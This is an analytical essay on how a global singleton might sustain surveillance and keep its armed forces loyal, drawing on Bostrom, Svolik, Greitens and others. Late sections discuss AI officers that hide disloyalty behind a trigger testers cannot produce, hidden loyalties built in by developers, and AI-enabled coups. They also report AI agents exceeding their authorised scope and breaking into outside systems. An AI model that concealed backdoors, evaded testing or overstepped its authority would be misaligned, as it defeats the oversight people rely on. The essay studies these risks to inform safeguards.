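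Bostrom's often-quoted figure of $140 a person a year is a hypothetical cost. He wrote that if the cost of monitoring fell to about that level, the world could monitor everyone for less than 1% of its output. The population is now 8.3 billion, according to IPS's *Planet Earth's Increasing Population of 8 Billion* (2026), so the total would be about $1.16 trillion a year. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projects world output this year of $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates and $222.8 trillion at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for local prices. Monitoring everyone would therefore take 0.92% of output at market rates and 0.52% at purchasing power parity. In 2019, the same calculation would have given about 1.2% and 0.8%, so his claim originally held only after adjusting for local prices.

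The market-rate figure is probably better for estimating the cost of chips and cameras, which sell at similar prices everywhere, while the adjusted figure is better for the wages of local officers. The $140 comes to 38 cents a day, which has to pay for the tag, the network, the analysis and the people who respond. Even a poor-quality video stream of one megabit per second produces about 4 terabytes per person per year, so the system would probably have to delete most footage quickly. Bostrom thinks a system at this price might save money overall, because it would nearly eliminate many crimes and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons.

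### Misses and false alarms

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. At exactly one in a million, there would be 8,300 such people in the world. Suppose a detector flags 99% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. It would catch about 8,217 and miss 83, but it would also flag 8.3 million innocent people, or about 1,000 for each person it correctly flagged.

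This detector is far better than any that exists, but it would still flag more innocent people per plotter than Bostrom imagines frightened governments accepting. He suggests that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every plotter, and that a state might lock up anyone with more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city. A person flagged by this detector has only about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. To reach a hundred innocent people per plotter, the detector would have to flag only about one innocent person in 10,000.

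Running a second check on everyone flagged reduces false alarms but increases misses. If it has the same error rates as the first check and its mistakes are independent, the number of innocent people flagged falls from 8.3 million to 8,300, about one for each real case, while the number of dangerous people missed roughly doubles, from 83 to 165. In practice the mistakes wouldn't be independent, because two systems are likely to flag the same innocent people, such as chemistry students with odd hobbies.

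The harm from a false alarm also depends on what happens next. If the tags produce 8.3 million false alarms a day and each takes an officer ten minutes to clear, about 173,000 officers working eight-hour shifts could handle them, a small force for a whole world. False alarms are tolerable if they lead to a question over an audio link, but disastrous if they lead to prison or a drone strike. Bostrom also mentions milder options, such as making only people on a long watch list wear tags, or barring people under only weak suspicion from the equipment an attack would require.

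Misses are harder to correct. Civilisation might survive if each of the 83 people destroyed one city. But if any one of them could destroy the world, the detector would need to catch 99.992% of the 8,300 to have an even chance of missing nobody.

Most of these people would never make a serious attempt, so it may be more useful to count attempts. To have even odds of lasting 1,000 years, a singleton must keep its total yearly risk to about 0.07%. If there are ten serious attempts a year and any success would end the order, it must stop all but about one in 14,000, even if it faces no other danger.

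A singleton would have difficulty knowing whether its system was this good, because a decade without an attack might mean that the system works or that nobody tried. It could have trusted testers stage harmless mock plots and count how many go undetected. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below one in 14,000, it would need to detect about 43,000 mock plots without a miss. The mock plots would also have to resemble real ones, including those that use methods nobody in the testing office has thought of. If even one real plot were discovered by luck, such as through a neighbour's call to the police, that would be strong evidence that the system is much worse than its operators believe.

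### One AI watcher for every person

Finnveden and colleagues describe a more thorough scheme, in which a dominant institution assigns a loyal, human-level AI system to watch each person constantly. They think stability would require far less, but they use the scheme to show that a shortage of trustworthy staff need not limit surveillance. If the AI systems really are loyal and as able as people, they can watch each citizen at least as closely as a dedicated human guard could.

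Finnveden and colleagues roughly estimated the cost from the 2022 price of renting eight Nvidia A100 chips, about $10 an hour. Together the chips perform between 10^15 and 10^16 operations a second, probably at least as much computing as a human brain does. Renting them all year costs $87,600, about 626 times the panopticon's $140.

Computing has become cheaper since then. The newer Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second, and in 2025 many cloud companies rented one out for between $2 and $3 an hour. At $2.50 an hour, renting one chip per person would cost $21,900 a year for each person.

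| Scheme | Cost per person per year | Cost for 8.3 billion people | Share of world output at market rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-tech Panopticon at Bostrom's price | $140 | $1.16 trillion | 0.92% |
| One AI watcher each, 2022 price | $87,600 | $727 trillion | 576% |
| One AI watcher each, one H100 at $2.50 an hour | $21,900 | $182 trillion | 144% |

The newer price is a quarter of the old one, partly because it is based on the low end of the range for computing power. The total still exceeds the world's annual economic output. Electricity would also be a problem. An H100 can draw about 700 watts, so 8.3 billion would need 5.8 terawatts, more than one and a half times the world's present average generation.

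According to *AGI and Lock-in*, the price of computation has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At those rates, the cost of a watcher would fall from $21,900 to $140 in 9 to 28 years. Finnveden and colleagues also expect advanced AI to make the world much richer and to lead to far more AI systems than people, so the watchers would use only a small part of total capacity.

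A singleton might not have to wait that long, because people don't need a human-level observer while they sleep or eat lunch. If cheap software did the routine watching and called in the human-level system 1% of the time, that system would cost about $219 per person a year, or 1.4% of world output. But the human-level system would see only what the cheap software flagged, so anything the software missed would go undetected.

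Watching other AI systems would be harder than watching people. A loyal watcher may not understand what a more capable system is doing or why, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution might have to stay at the forefront of AI, possibly by banning any system better than its own. The scheme also depends on the watchers staying loyal, just as any singleton would depend on the loyalty of its armed forces.

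### Watching chokepoints instead

Some dangerous acts depend on a material or machine that few people have. A singleton could watch the supply of that item and leave most people alone. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), Nielsen, a physicist, calculates that electricity with the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000. Nuclear bombs stay out of private hands because plutonium and enriched uranium are hard to make or obtain.

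The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already inspects this chokepoint. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for one bomb. If a state diverts that much directly usable material, the agency aims to detect it within about a month. Its regular budget for nuclear verification is around €150 million a year, and the panopticon would cost several thousand times as much.

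Inspections can miss what a state does not declare. Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme in the 1980s while under IAEA inspection, and the agency learned the extent of it only after the 1991 Gulf War. The inspectors had mainly checked the material and sites that Iraq declared. In 1997 the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives it wider access in countries that accept it. A singleton could make such access compulsory everywhere, so it should do better than the IAEA, but it would still need intelligence about undeclared sites.

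DNA synthesis is a weaker chokepoint. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories wouldn't own synthesis machines. He also recommends background checks for staff in some laboratories and stricter checks on customers. Many DNA companies already compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences. Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues used AI to redesign known toxins on a computer and found that screening software missed many of the new versions (*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, 2025). After the suppliers updated their software, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. That is a large improvement, but a 3% miss rate is hundreds of times higher than the one in 14,000 calculated above.

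Besides getting an order past screening, an attacker would need skill, equipment and time, and each of these offers another chance of detection. If four independent checks each missed 3% of attackers, the chance of getting past all four would be less than one in a million. Real checks are not fully independent, so the true chance would be higher. Even so, several mediocre barriers may stop more attackers than one very good one, and intrude less on privacy.

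AI chips are easier to count than strands of DNA, because very few companies can make the best ones. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the AI model they are training. Developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips to check that the snapshots match the records. Inspectors don't need to examine every chip, because if 1% of the chips in a data centre hold evidence of a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

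A later proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that opposes building superintelligence for now, goes much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen such chips cost roughly half a million dollars, so the rule would cover many universities and small companies as well as giant data centres.

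The threshold is this low partly because AI methods keep improving. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halves about every eight months. If that continued for five years, a training run that now needs 1,000 chips would need about six, and copying a finished model would still be easier than training one. The singleton would have to keep lowering its threshold until it was inspecting ordinary offices, or else restrict the research that makes training more efficient.

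Chokepoints can therefore protect a singleton against known technologies for as long as their ingredients stay scarce. They would not work against easy nukes, because everyone would already have the materials at home. A singleton could start with chokepoints and extend its surveillance only when one of them begins to fail, but Bostrom doubts that there would be time. A panopticon would take years to build, while a blogger might explain how anyone could use a published result to kill millions within a week of its appearing in a journal.

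### What surveillance has done in East Germany and China

East Germany probably had the most intensive surveillance of a whole population before computers. In 1989, its secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff and between 170,000 and 190,000 informers in a country of 16 million. Together they made up about one in every 60 people.

Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, studied the lasting effects of Stasi surveillance. Some East German counties had many more informers per head than others. Because these counties might also have differed in other ways, the study compared neighbouring counties on either side of district borders. Each district had its own Stasi office, and some offices recruited more heavily than others for reasons that had little to do with conditions at the border. After reunification, people in the more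 heavily watched counties trusted strangers and institutions less. They also had lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment.

Bostrom suggests that better policing could create a climate of trust, in which people cooperate more because they have less to fear from each other. Evidence from the Stasi suggests the opposite, although Stasi informers were secret and often colleagues or friends. A camera that everyone knows about might do less damage to people's trust in their neighbours, but it's less clear why the same would be true of their trust in the government. The Stasi also failed to keep its own state in power. In autumn 1989, it knew a great deal about the opposition, but the government wasn't willing to shoot the huge crowds of protesters.

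In China, digital surveillance seems to have worked better for the authorities. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with almost 3 million government contracts. Local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest in their area. People protest more in good weather, so the study used weather to test whether the technology worked. Good weather increased unrest less in places that had already bought more of the technology.

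Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) looked at how surveillance changes the way a government treats its citizens. A dictator who can't tell opponents from supporters has some reason to keep everyone reasonably content. With better information, he can arrest the opponents and spend less on everyone else. Xu tracked Chinese counties before and after they introduced digital surveillance systems, and compared them with counties that had not yet done so. The systems led counties to spend more on public security, arrest more political activists and provide fewer public goods.

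Neither Chinese study shows that surveillance can catch a lone person planning mass murder. The evidence is strongest that surveillance can suppress protest, which is the use its critics fear most. A protest needs many people willing to appear in public, and the prospect of being recognised can deter most of them. The apocalyptic residual is tiny, secretive and by definition impossible to deter.

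Some evidence from counterterrorism suggests that collecting data about everyone doesn't guarantee finding the few who pose a threat. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an American government watchdog, reviewed the National Security Agency's bulk collection of domestic telephone records. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. It judged a separate programme, which targeted particular foreigners abroad, to be valuable. Phone records reveal much less than a camera around someone's neck, so these findings don't prove that the panopticon would fail.

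### Is the world vulnerable?

The case for universal surveillance is only as strong as the reasons to believe that black balls exist. Bostrom leaves open whether they do, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that they don't. Nielsen proposes the Friendly World Hypothesis, a roughly opposite view that even if the world stays semi-anarchic, it is extremely unlikely that any set of capabilities will make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable. He thinks most people who work on technology assume the friendly view without defending it.

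No ordinary experiment could settle whether the hypothesis is true. As Nielsen notes, someone could refute the friendly view by inventing a cheap technology that wipes everyone out, but even that wouldn't show that disaster had been near-inevitable. The hypothesis also concerns all possible future technologies, and people can examine only a few of them. Its truth depends on a society's defenses as well as on physics, since a pathogen is less dangerous to a population with immunity and fire is less dangerous in a city with fire engines. Cheap protection could therefore remove a vulnerability without surveillance.

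To show how a danger could stay hidden, Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand, whose grains have a thin coating that keeps them from reacting. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, because carbon dioxide normally puts fires out. But burning magnesium is hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so a spark and a little oxygen might set the whole landscape alight. The inhabitants would find this absurd until they understood the chemistry, and then any of them could start the fire. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example shows that a long history without disaster is weak evidence of safety.

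The astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks it would be better to look for black balls before anyone draws them. His paper *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* proposes mapping possible technologies and how they depend on one another, so that governments could see where the dangerous ones are and steer research away from them. He compares this to a car mechanic, who doesn't need to monitor every part of a car because he knows which ones tend to fail. The comparison is a bit optimistic, because mechanics learned which parts fail from thousands of broken cars, and nobody has seen a civilisation destroyed by its own invention. A singleton could still use a partial map to decide which chokepoints to watch, which would be far less intrusive than the panopticon.

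Ćirković also argues that surveillance could create the people it is meant to catch. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father. If totalitarian rule radicalises people in this way, a harsher singleton would have a larger apocalyptic residual. His evidence is mostly fictional, so the size of the effect is unknown. By the same reasoning that makes halving the residual so ineffective, doubling it would raise the risk that a new technology proves devastating by only 5 or 10%. But once a technology exists that lets one person destroy a city, doubling the residual would double the number of dangerous people whom surveillance misses.

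### Abuse, conformity and encryption

Bostrom accepts that his proposals have serious drawbacks and doesn't claim that they would be desirable overall. Improved social control could help a despot prevent rebellion or an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else. He limits his argument to acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, so it doesn't support monitoring political opinions. But a camera that can detect someone making a bomb can also detect someone printing leaflets, and only the rules and the people applying them restrict it to detecting bomb-making.

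People may also censor themselves, even if nobody abuses the system. Bostrom expects that some would become more guarded and conventional if everything they did were on the record. Jonathon Penney found signs of this on a small scale in *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016). Traffic to a set of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in June 2013, although reading those articles was legal. Bostrom has no direct answer to this problem, but weighs it against benefits such as less crime and less need for harsh punishment.

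Encryption would hinder the panopticon less than it hinders today's police. Bostrom writes that the authorities wouldn't have to break any codes, because the tags could show them what people type and what appears on their screens. This works only while a person is at the keyboard. An AI program running on a remote server could plan an attack without displaying anything a tag could record, so the singleton would also need access to the data centres.

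The hardest objection for Bostrom concerns timing. The system might have to work within hours of a discovery, so he considers building it in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who warned that even if officials used such a system lawfully for years, it would be hard to dismantle and very dangerous if the wrong people took it over. Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic, and that some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting to avoid devastation.

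To reduce that risk, he suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. Nielsen similarly aims for "provably beneficial surveillance", a system with very strong guarantees that it suppresses catastrophic risks and leaves people at least as free as they are now. Neither has a finished design, but Nielsen is encouraged that most past surveillance had little outside oversight, since this means many obvious safeguards remain untried.

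Requiring independent permission for surveillance poses a particular problem for a singleton. If an outside body can switch off the surveillance, it can block the singleton on a matter of survival, and the singleton isn't supreme. The bodies that give permission would therefore have to be part of the singleton, as courts are part of a state. They would need enough independence to refuse improper requests and would have to be able to approve proper ones within hours.

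## Keeping armed forces and officials loyal

Armies and surveillance systems are useful to a singleton only if the people who run them obey it. Those people are also best able to overthrow it, because they have the weapons, the communications and access to the leaders. A coup may need only a few battalions if the other units stay in their barracks, while an uprising needs huge crowds willing to risk being shot.

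### How dictators lose power

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. He excluded natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. He could establish what happened in 303 of these cases.

| What removed the leader | Leaders | Share |
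|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| A popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Insiders removed between 65% and 69% of all 316 leaders, depending on how many of the 13 unclear cases were their work. Svolik calls any removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers took part. He counts Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 as one, so armies were not responsible for all of these removals.

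But some of the uprisings succeeded only because the enforcers stopped obeying orders. In December 1989, the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu ordered his security forces to disperse a hostile crowd in Bucharest. Protests then spread across the country, and the army refused to keep using force. Ceaușescu was arrested within three days and shot after a summary military trial. Svolik's introduction uses this as its example of a popular uprising, but the protesters might well have lost if the army had kept shooting.

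A singleton could lose its leader in a palace coup and keep its supremacy, provided the new rulers took over the whole government and armed forces. The Soviet Union, for example, was as powerful the day after Khrushchev's fall as the day before. A coup that half succeeds is more dangerous, because it may leave two commanders each controlling part of the armed forces, with neither supreme.

Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. If half of all attempts against a singleton succeeded and every success ended the order, it could face no more than about one attempt every 720 years to have even odds of lasting 1,000 years, even with no other dangers.

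### Why rulers and their allies fall out

Svolik argues that dictators have to solve two problems. The first, authoritarian control, is keeping down a population that might revolt. The second, authoritarian power-sharing, is getting along with the generals, party leaders and others the dictator needs in order to rule. Power-sharing is difficult because no independent authority can enforce a deal between a dictator and his allies, and either side may resort to violence.

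The dictator would like more power at his allies' expense, and all they can do to deter him is threaten to remove him. But a rebellion may fail, so if he takes only a little more power, they may decide that rebelling isn't worth the risk. Each time he gets away with it, rebelling becomes harder. If this happens often enough, he becomes what Svolik calls an established autocrat, whose allies can no longer threaten him. Most dictators never get that far, because their allies stop them first.

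Established autocrats usually lose power in some other way. Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign army removed Saddam Hussein, and an uprising brought down Muammar Gaddafi. A singleton would face no foreign army, so a person who gained this kind of control over it would mainly have to fear revolt and death.

A ruling committee can make power-sharing more stable if it meets regularly and follows formal rules. Its members learn what the leader is doing, so they are less likely to launch a coup over a misunderstanding, and they can easily see when the leader breaks the rules. Svolik's main example is the Chinese Communist Party, whose leadership changes had become regular by 2012. But in 2018 China's legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency, and in 2022 Xi Jinping began a third term as party leader. Both moves were public, but no one was able or willing to stop them.

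### Private rewards and public goods

A government also has to give its supporters a reason to stay loyal. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out selectorate theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) to explain which rewards a government will choose. The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. It may be about half the voters in a democracy and a few dozen officers in a military regime.

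Suppose a leader has $10 billion to spend. Dividing it among a coalition of 1,000 people would give each of them $10 million. Spending it on public goods such as hospitals and honest courts might be worth $20 to every person in the country, including each member of the coalition. The 1,000 supporters would prefer the cash. But if the coalition had more than 500 million members, each one's share would be less than $20, and public goods would be the better way to keep their support. In general, a leader with a budget of *B* should prefer public goods worth *v* to each person once the coalition has more than *B*/*v* members.

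Supporters are also easier to keep loyal when the selectorate is much larger than the coalition. If 1,000 supporters come from a selectorate of a million, a challenger can easily replace them, and each has perhaps a 0.1% chance of a place in the next coalition. They would lose a lot by defecting, so the leader can pay them less and still keep them. If the coalition is half the selectorate, the chance is about 50%, and supporters have much less reason to stay loyal. A world dictatorship with a tiny coalition and billions of possible replacements should therefore be able to buy loyalty cheaply.

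This seems too optimistic about the dictator's position. In the simple model, supporters choose between a leader and a challenger, but armed supporters can also take power themselves, and judging by Svolik's figures, insiders often do. The evidence for the theory is also contested. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that much of its original statistical support disappeared once the tests controlled properly for democracy. Morrow and his colleagues replied with new tests that they said still supported the theory's main predictions.

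Leaders can also change the institutions that determine whose support they need. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, argue that leaders liberalise when they mainly fear the masses and become more autocratic when they mainly fear the elite. They tested this by estimating the risks of revolution and coup from factors including the leader's health, which matters because a leader who may soon die can't promise rewards for long. If they are right, institutions designed to protect a singleton against one threat may have to change when the other grows, and a ruler may start to change them before any plot or protest is visible.

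### What governments do to prevent coups

Many rulers set up rival armed forces, so that no single force can take the capital without fighting another. Saddam Hussein had a Popular Army, a Republican Guard, a Special Republican Guard and a militia called Saddam's Fedayeen alongside the regular army. Erica De Bruin found in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who have rival forces. But creating a new force makes an attempt more likely in the short term, because existing officers resent the competition. A coup that meets armed resistance can also turn into a civil war, which could be worse for a singleton than a quick coup.

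Rotating commanders stops them from building a personal following. The first Song emperor of China took power in a coup in 960, and his dynasty moved generals between units so that soldiers and commanders would not become attached to each other. But rotated commanders know less about their troops and the places they are supposed to defend.

Purges remove officers suspected of disloyalty. Stalin's purge of 1937–38 killed three of the Red Army's five marshals and removed much of its senior command, and the army then performed badly against Finland in the winter of 1939–40. Purges can also provoke the coups they are meant to prevent, because officers who expect to be next have little to lose. They are safest when officers are too weak or disorganised to resist, but the ruler then has the least need for them.

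A ruler can instead give the armed forces a share in the regime's success. The Egyptian army owns factories, farms and construction companies, so its officers would lose a great deal if the regime collapsed. They would also lose from reforms that exposed those businesses to competition. If a singleton bought loyalty this way, its army might be able to block economic decisions, including those about taxes or land.

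Professional norms are a less burdensome way to keep officers loyal. In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), Samuel Huntington argued that civilians should give officers wide freedom in military matters and expect them to stay out of politics in return. He reasoned that officers who see themselves as experts serving whichever government is in office will have no wish to replace it. Samuel Finer objected in *The Man on Horseback* (1962) that professionalism can have the opposite effect, since officers may come to believe that they serve the nation rather than the government of the day, and that they understand the nation's interests better than the government does. Finer thought soldiers must also accept the principle that civilians are supreme. A government can teach this principle but can't easily check whether soldiers believe it.

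### How coup-proofing weakens an army

Measures that make an army less able to carry out a coup (coup-proofing) tend to make it worse at fighting. Coups and modern battles both require officers who trust each other, communicate freely and act without waiting for orders. Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt studied wars between states from 1967 to 1999 and found that armies with more coup-proofing lost more soldiers for each enemy soldier they killed.

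Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) describes how Saddam Hussein, early in the Iran–Iraq War, promoted officers for loyalty, restricted their training and made them refer even small decisions upwards. Iraq's army performed poorly despite its superior equipment. After serious defeats in 1986, he relaxed these rules for some units, especially in the Republican Guard, and those units led the successful offensives of 1988. The country and the dictator were the same, which makes it more likely that the rules had caused much of the army's poor performance.

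A singleton has no foreign enemies, so it might accept a worse army, as long as that army can still defeat any region that rearms. If coup-proofing makes its troops fight half as well, the three-to-one advantage that attackers are supposed to need becomes six to one, and a region can hold out with about 14% of the world's military force instead of 25%.

If the singleton disarmed every region, it would have fewer officers to keep loyal, but a small group of them might then be able to seize the whole world.

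### One secret police or several

Secret police forces pose a similar problem, which Sheena Chestnut Greitens calls the coercive dilemma in *Dictators and their Secret Police* (2016). To guard against a coup, a dictator should split the security services into competing agencies and recruit from a narrow group he trusts, such as his own ethnic group or region. To guard against popular unrest, he should have a single agency, or several under one coordinator, that recruits from the whole society. He can't do both fully, so he has to decide which threat worries him more.

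According to Greitens, fragmented agencies are worse at gathering intelligence and more violent. Competing services have reasons to be harsher than each other, and officers from a narrow group lack good sources among the rest of the population. Since they can't tell who the opponents are, they hurt more people. A unified service with informers throughout the population can single out a few opponents early, often without killing them.

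Chile is a useful case because the same military government ruled before and after its security services were reorganised. Greitens classes the services as fragmented from 1973 to 1977 and unitary after that. State violence was high in the early years and fell later. The reorganisation may have reduced the violence, but by 1977 the government had also killed, imprisoned or exiled many of its opponents, so it had fewer left to attack.

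The dilemma is especially awkward for a singleton that needs preventive policing. To find a handful of people planning mass murder, it would want one service with broad access to information, but that service would also be well placed to plan a coup. If the service were split up, a plot could go unnoticed in the gaps between agencies. The singleton might do better to keep the information in one unarmed service and divide the armed units among other agencies, which would depend on that service for information. Even then, the unarmed service could blackmail officials or hide a plot by its friends.

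The choice may also depend too much on the circumstances in which the singleton takes power. Greitens concludes that autocrats design their security services around whichever threat looks greatest when they take power. A new singleton would have absorbed the armies and governments of many former states, so its leaders would probably fear rival elites most and choose fragmentation. By the time dangerous individuals became the greater threat, each agency would have an interest in keeping its independence. Greitens also finds that fragmented services are slower to notice when threats change.

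Watching the whole world would take very many people. Greitens calculates that the Soviet Union had one internal security officer for every 5,830 people, and that North Korea had one security worker, counting informers, for every 40. For the whole world, the Soviet ratio would mean about 1.4 million people and the North Korean ratio more than 200 million. A singleton that relied on this many human watchers would need other watchers to check on them.

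### What a democratic singleton would use

A democratic singleton would have too large a winning coalition to buy its loyalty with private rewards, and it couldn't purge officers at will, so it would rely mostly on dividing legal authority over force. The US Constitution, for example, makes the president commander-in-chief but forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time. A president who wanted to use the army against Congress would need Congress to renew its funding within two years, or would have to openly break the law. Courts can also deter soldiers from carrying out plainly illegal orders by punishing those who do.

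Elections also reduce the temptation to stage a coup. A politician who loses office can hope to win it back in a few years, while a failed coup may mean prison or death. This works only if the losers believe the next election will be fair. Since no outside power could guarantee fair elections in a singleton, its own courts, regional governments and voters would have to be ready to resist a ruler who cancelled one.

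Rich democracies have had very few coups, but it is hard to know how much of this is due to their institutions. John Londregan and Keith Poole found in 1990 that coups were 21 times as likely in the poorest countries they studied as in the richest. A democratic world government would include all of today's poor countries. Those countries might face fewer coups, though, if the world government made them richer or if their soldiers served under its command.

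Soldiers in a world army might also put their home regions first. The Yugoslav People's Army recruited from every republic and taught its soldiers to be loyal to Yugoslavia. When Slovenia and Croatia declared independence in 1991, many soldiers from those republics deserted, and the army became increasingly Serbian. Units that mix soldiers from different regions give some protection against this, but they also make repression easier, because soldiers may be more willing to shoot at strangers than at their neighbours. A democratic singleton would have to weigh the risk of secession against the risk of its own government using the army to repress citizens.

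Warning signs visible from outside include a new guard unit that reports only to the leader, promotions that go to relatives and old friends, and a ruling committee or legislature that stops meeting on schedule. Delays in carrying out unpopular orders may mean that officers are waiting to see who will win. The absence of coup attempts is only weak evidence that the army is loyal, since plotters may still be waiting.

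### Replacing people with machines

A singleton might avoid the loyalty problem by using artificial general intelligence in place of soldiers and officials. *AGI and Lock-in* distinguishes two kinds of rebellion. In the first, essential supporters such as soldiers launch a coup or allow one. In the second, rebels win even though the state's supporters oppose them throughout. If AI systems aligned with the singleton's goal did all the essential work, it would have no essential human supporters who could betray it. The second kind of rebellion would also be hopeless if the singleton were strong enough.

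The argument requires AI systems to be aligned only in Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's sense, which means they can make mistakes but never try to bring down the institution they serve. An aligned AI officer might misread a map and lose a battle, but would never join a plot. Ordinary mistakes are rarely disastrous for an institution that keeps backups of everything, because they aren't aimed at its weak points.

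Finnveden and his colleagues also think a dominant institution would face a fairly easy version of the alignment problem. AI systems of about human ability would be enough, and their values would only have to be close to those of the institution's founders. Because the institution could ban competing systems, its own could be slow and expensive, and it would have time to study them thoroughly. Finnveden and his colleagues accept that nobody has solved even this version yet, and that people currently know less about predicting and controlling advanced AI than about predicting and controlling each other.

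Machines would be easier to test than soldiers. The institution could place copies of an AI officer in thousands of simulated crises, some offering a chance to join a coup, and see what each copy does. Testers at least as capable as the system should be able to notice any clue that would reveal the test. They might also be able to examine its internal computations for signs of deceit, or alter its beliefs to see what it would do if it were sure that nobody was watching.

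However, a disloyal system could wait for a signal that the testers can't produce. For example, multiplying two very large prime numbers is easy, but finding the primes from their product can be practically impossible. A system could behave perfectly until someone showed it the two prime factors of a particular number, and no simulation would reveal the problem, because the testers wouldn't know the factors. Finnveden and his colleagues suggest supervising a system whenever it meets a kind of input not seen in testing, and using transparency tools to look for hidden intentions. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could make its AI systems very transparent, but they are far from certain.

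Copies also tend to fail together. If each of 100 officers independently had a 1% chance of joining a coup that needed 30 of them, the coup would almost certainly never happen. If the officers were instead 100 copies of one AI system that had a 1% chance of being secretly disloyal, there would be a 1% chance that all of them joined. Using several systems with different designs and developers would help, though systems with similar training might still share a flaw. The goals of an institution's AI systems might also drift over time.

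Reports from 2026 give little reason to trust current systems with this much power. OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, described AI agents that went beyond their authorised scope in tests and broke into outside organisations' systems, in one case involving hundreds of agents. In September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the release of a newer model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

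*AGI and Lock-in* is about what a rich institution could eventually build without competitors, whereas companies built the 2026 systems in a race, so these failures don't refute it. But a government that replaced its soldiers with systems like these would be trading a familiar danger for one it doesn't understand. Overstepping is a serious fault in an enforcer even without disloyalty, because an AI police force that ignores the limits on its authority could start a conflict its government never wanted.

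### Whom the machines would obey

*AGI and Lock-in* describes AI systems that are loyal to an institution and its goal, but someone still has to choose that goal and give the orders. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let a very small group, perhaps even one person, seize power. Until now, even dictators have needed many people to cooperate with them, but if AI systems can do those people's jobs, a would-be ruler no longer has to persuade or pay them.

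Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which this could happen:

- A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally.
- A developer could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the army later buys, so that they appear to obey the government until the developer tells them otherwise.
- A few people in a company or government could keep the most capable AI for themselves, and use it to plan a takeover or develop weapons that nobody else can match.

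In Svolik's terms, automation would help a ruler become an established autocrat. Every post he fills with a machine removes somebody who could have joined a rebellion, and each replacement might look like an ordinary efficiency measure. Selectorate theory predicts that as the winning coalition shrinks towards one person, the ruler no longer needs to reward anybody, and public goods depend entirely on whether he cares about the public.

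A singleton would be an especially attractive target for a takeover, because whoever controlled its machines would control everything in its domain. The takeover might not end the singleton, since a democratic world government could become a personal dictatorship and remain supreme, although almost everyone would have lost their say. The takeover could also fail completely if the plotters were wrong about their AI's loyalty. Most people would oppose the plan, so the plotters would have few humans to help check what the systems were doing, which would make it easier for disloyal systems to take power for themselves.

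Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against using AI to seize power, regular audits for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent bodies access to the most capable systems. Democracies divide control of their armies in a similar way. These measures have to be in place before the army is automated, because a group that already controls an automated army does not have to accept an audit.

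### The right to refuse

When a government needs people to carry out its orders, those people can refuse. In March 1920, Wolfgang Kapp and a group of rebel troops seized Berlin. The army's leaders would not order their soldiers to fire on the rebels, and the elected German government had to flee. But Kapp's government lasted only four days, as civil servants refused to work for him, the central bank would not give him money, and workers went on a general strike.

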